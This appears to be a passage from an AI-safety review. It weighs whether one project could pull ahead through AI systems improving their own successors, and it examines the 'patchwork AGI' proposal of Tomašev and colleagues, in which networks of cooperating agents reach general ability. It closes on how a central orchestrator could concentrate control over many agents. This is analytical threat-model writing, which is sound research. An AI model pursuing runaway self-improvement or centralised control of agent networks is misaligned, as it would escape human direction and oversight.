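The leading companies have also stayed close to one another in ability, and none of their models leads every test. So far, models that are good at some kinds of task have tended to be good at others, but several companies have built such models. One project could still get far ahead if its AI systems began to improve their own successors too fast for rivals to keep up. Yudkowsky's main argument was about such self-improvement, and the present rankings do not rule it out.

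### A general intelligence made of many agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a proposal similar to Drexler's in *Distributional AGI Safety*, but theirs is about how general intelligence might first appear. They suggest that a network of cooperating agents may be able to do everything people routinely do before any single agent can. They call such a network a patchwork AGI.

In one example of a patchwork AGI, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have written alone. The first agent plans the work and asks the second to search for news and company filings. The third extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and the fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. If people supplied some of the missing skills, the network would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long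 as the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

Tomašev and colleagues assume two trade-offs. One is between ability and cost, since the best models are too expensive for most tasks and businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. The other comes from scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and guides it through a job. Scaffolding designed for financial reports may make an agent better at those and worse at other work.

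Later prices, such as those of Muse Wonder and the far cheaper Muse Ember, are strong evidence of a trade-off between ability and cost. But Muse Ember is also a general model, so its low price explains why agents of different sizes would work together, not why each subject would have its own model.

The trade-off from scaffolding is easier to avoid, because a developer can put different scaffolding around copies of the same model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may be copies of one model, and think this would reduce conflict between them. The finance agent and the legal agent would then have the same weights but different tools and instructions, and a single developer could supply the whole network.

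Single models have also overcome some of the limits that made teamwork necessary. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could complete only software tasks that would take a person less than about three hours. In November 2026, the research organisation METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Both figures are the length of task that a model completes half the time. An agent that can do a day's work needs less help from others, although a team of such agents can attempt larger projects.

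There is also evidence for the proposal. Clark quotes the AI company Noeri, which reports that a small model directing a team of other models and tools can outperform the leading models. This supports the idea that coordination can add ability, but it may not support specialisation, because some of the other models in the team might be large general ones.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising a patchwork AGI as a network that routinely solves problems none of its members could solve alone, across a broad enough range of tasks. Researchers could test for this by comparing the network with its best member, given the same tools and computing time. If that member did just as well, the network's ability would come from one general model rather than from cooperation between specialists.

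The proposal does not settle who would be in control. Tomašev and colleagues describe a mature patchwork as a decentralised economy in which people mainly direct and check the agents' work. But they also consider a network with a central orchestrator, an agent that assigns each part of a job to other agents. *Orchestrating Intelligence* warns that an orchestrator could direct enormous AI resources while having few abilities of its own. If every agent had to get its work from the same orchestrator, the orchestrator's owner could decide which agents stayed in use. If agents could find partners directly or switch to a rival orchestrator, their owners would be more independent, even if all the agents ran on the same model.
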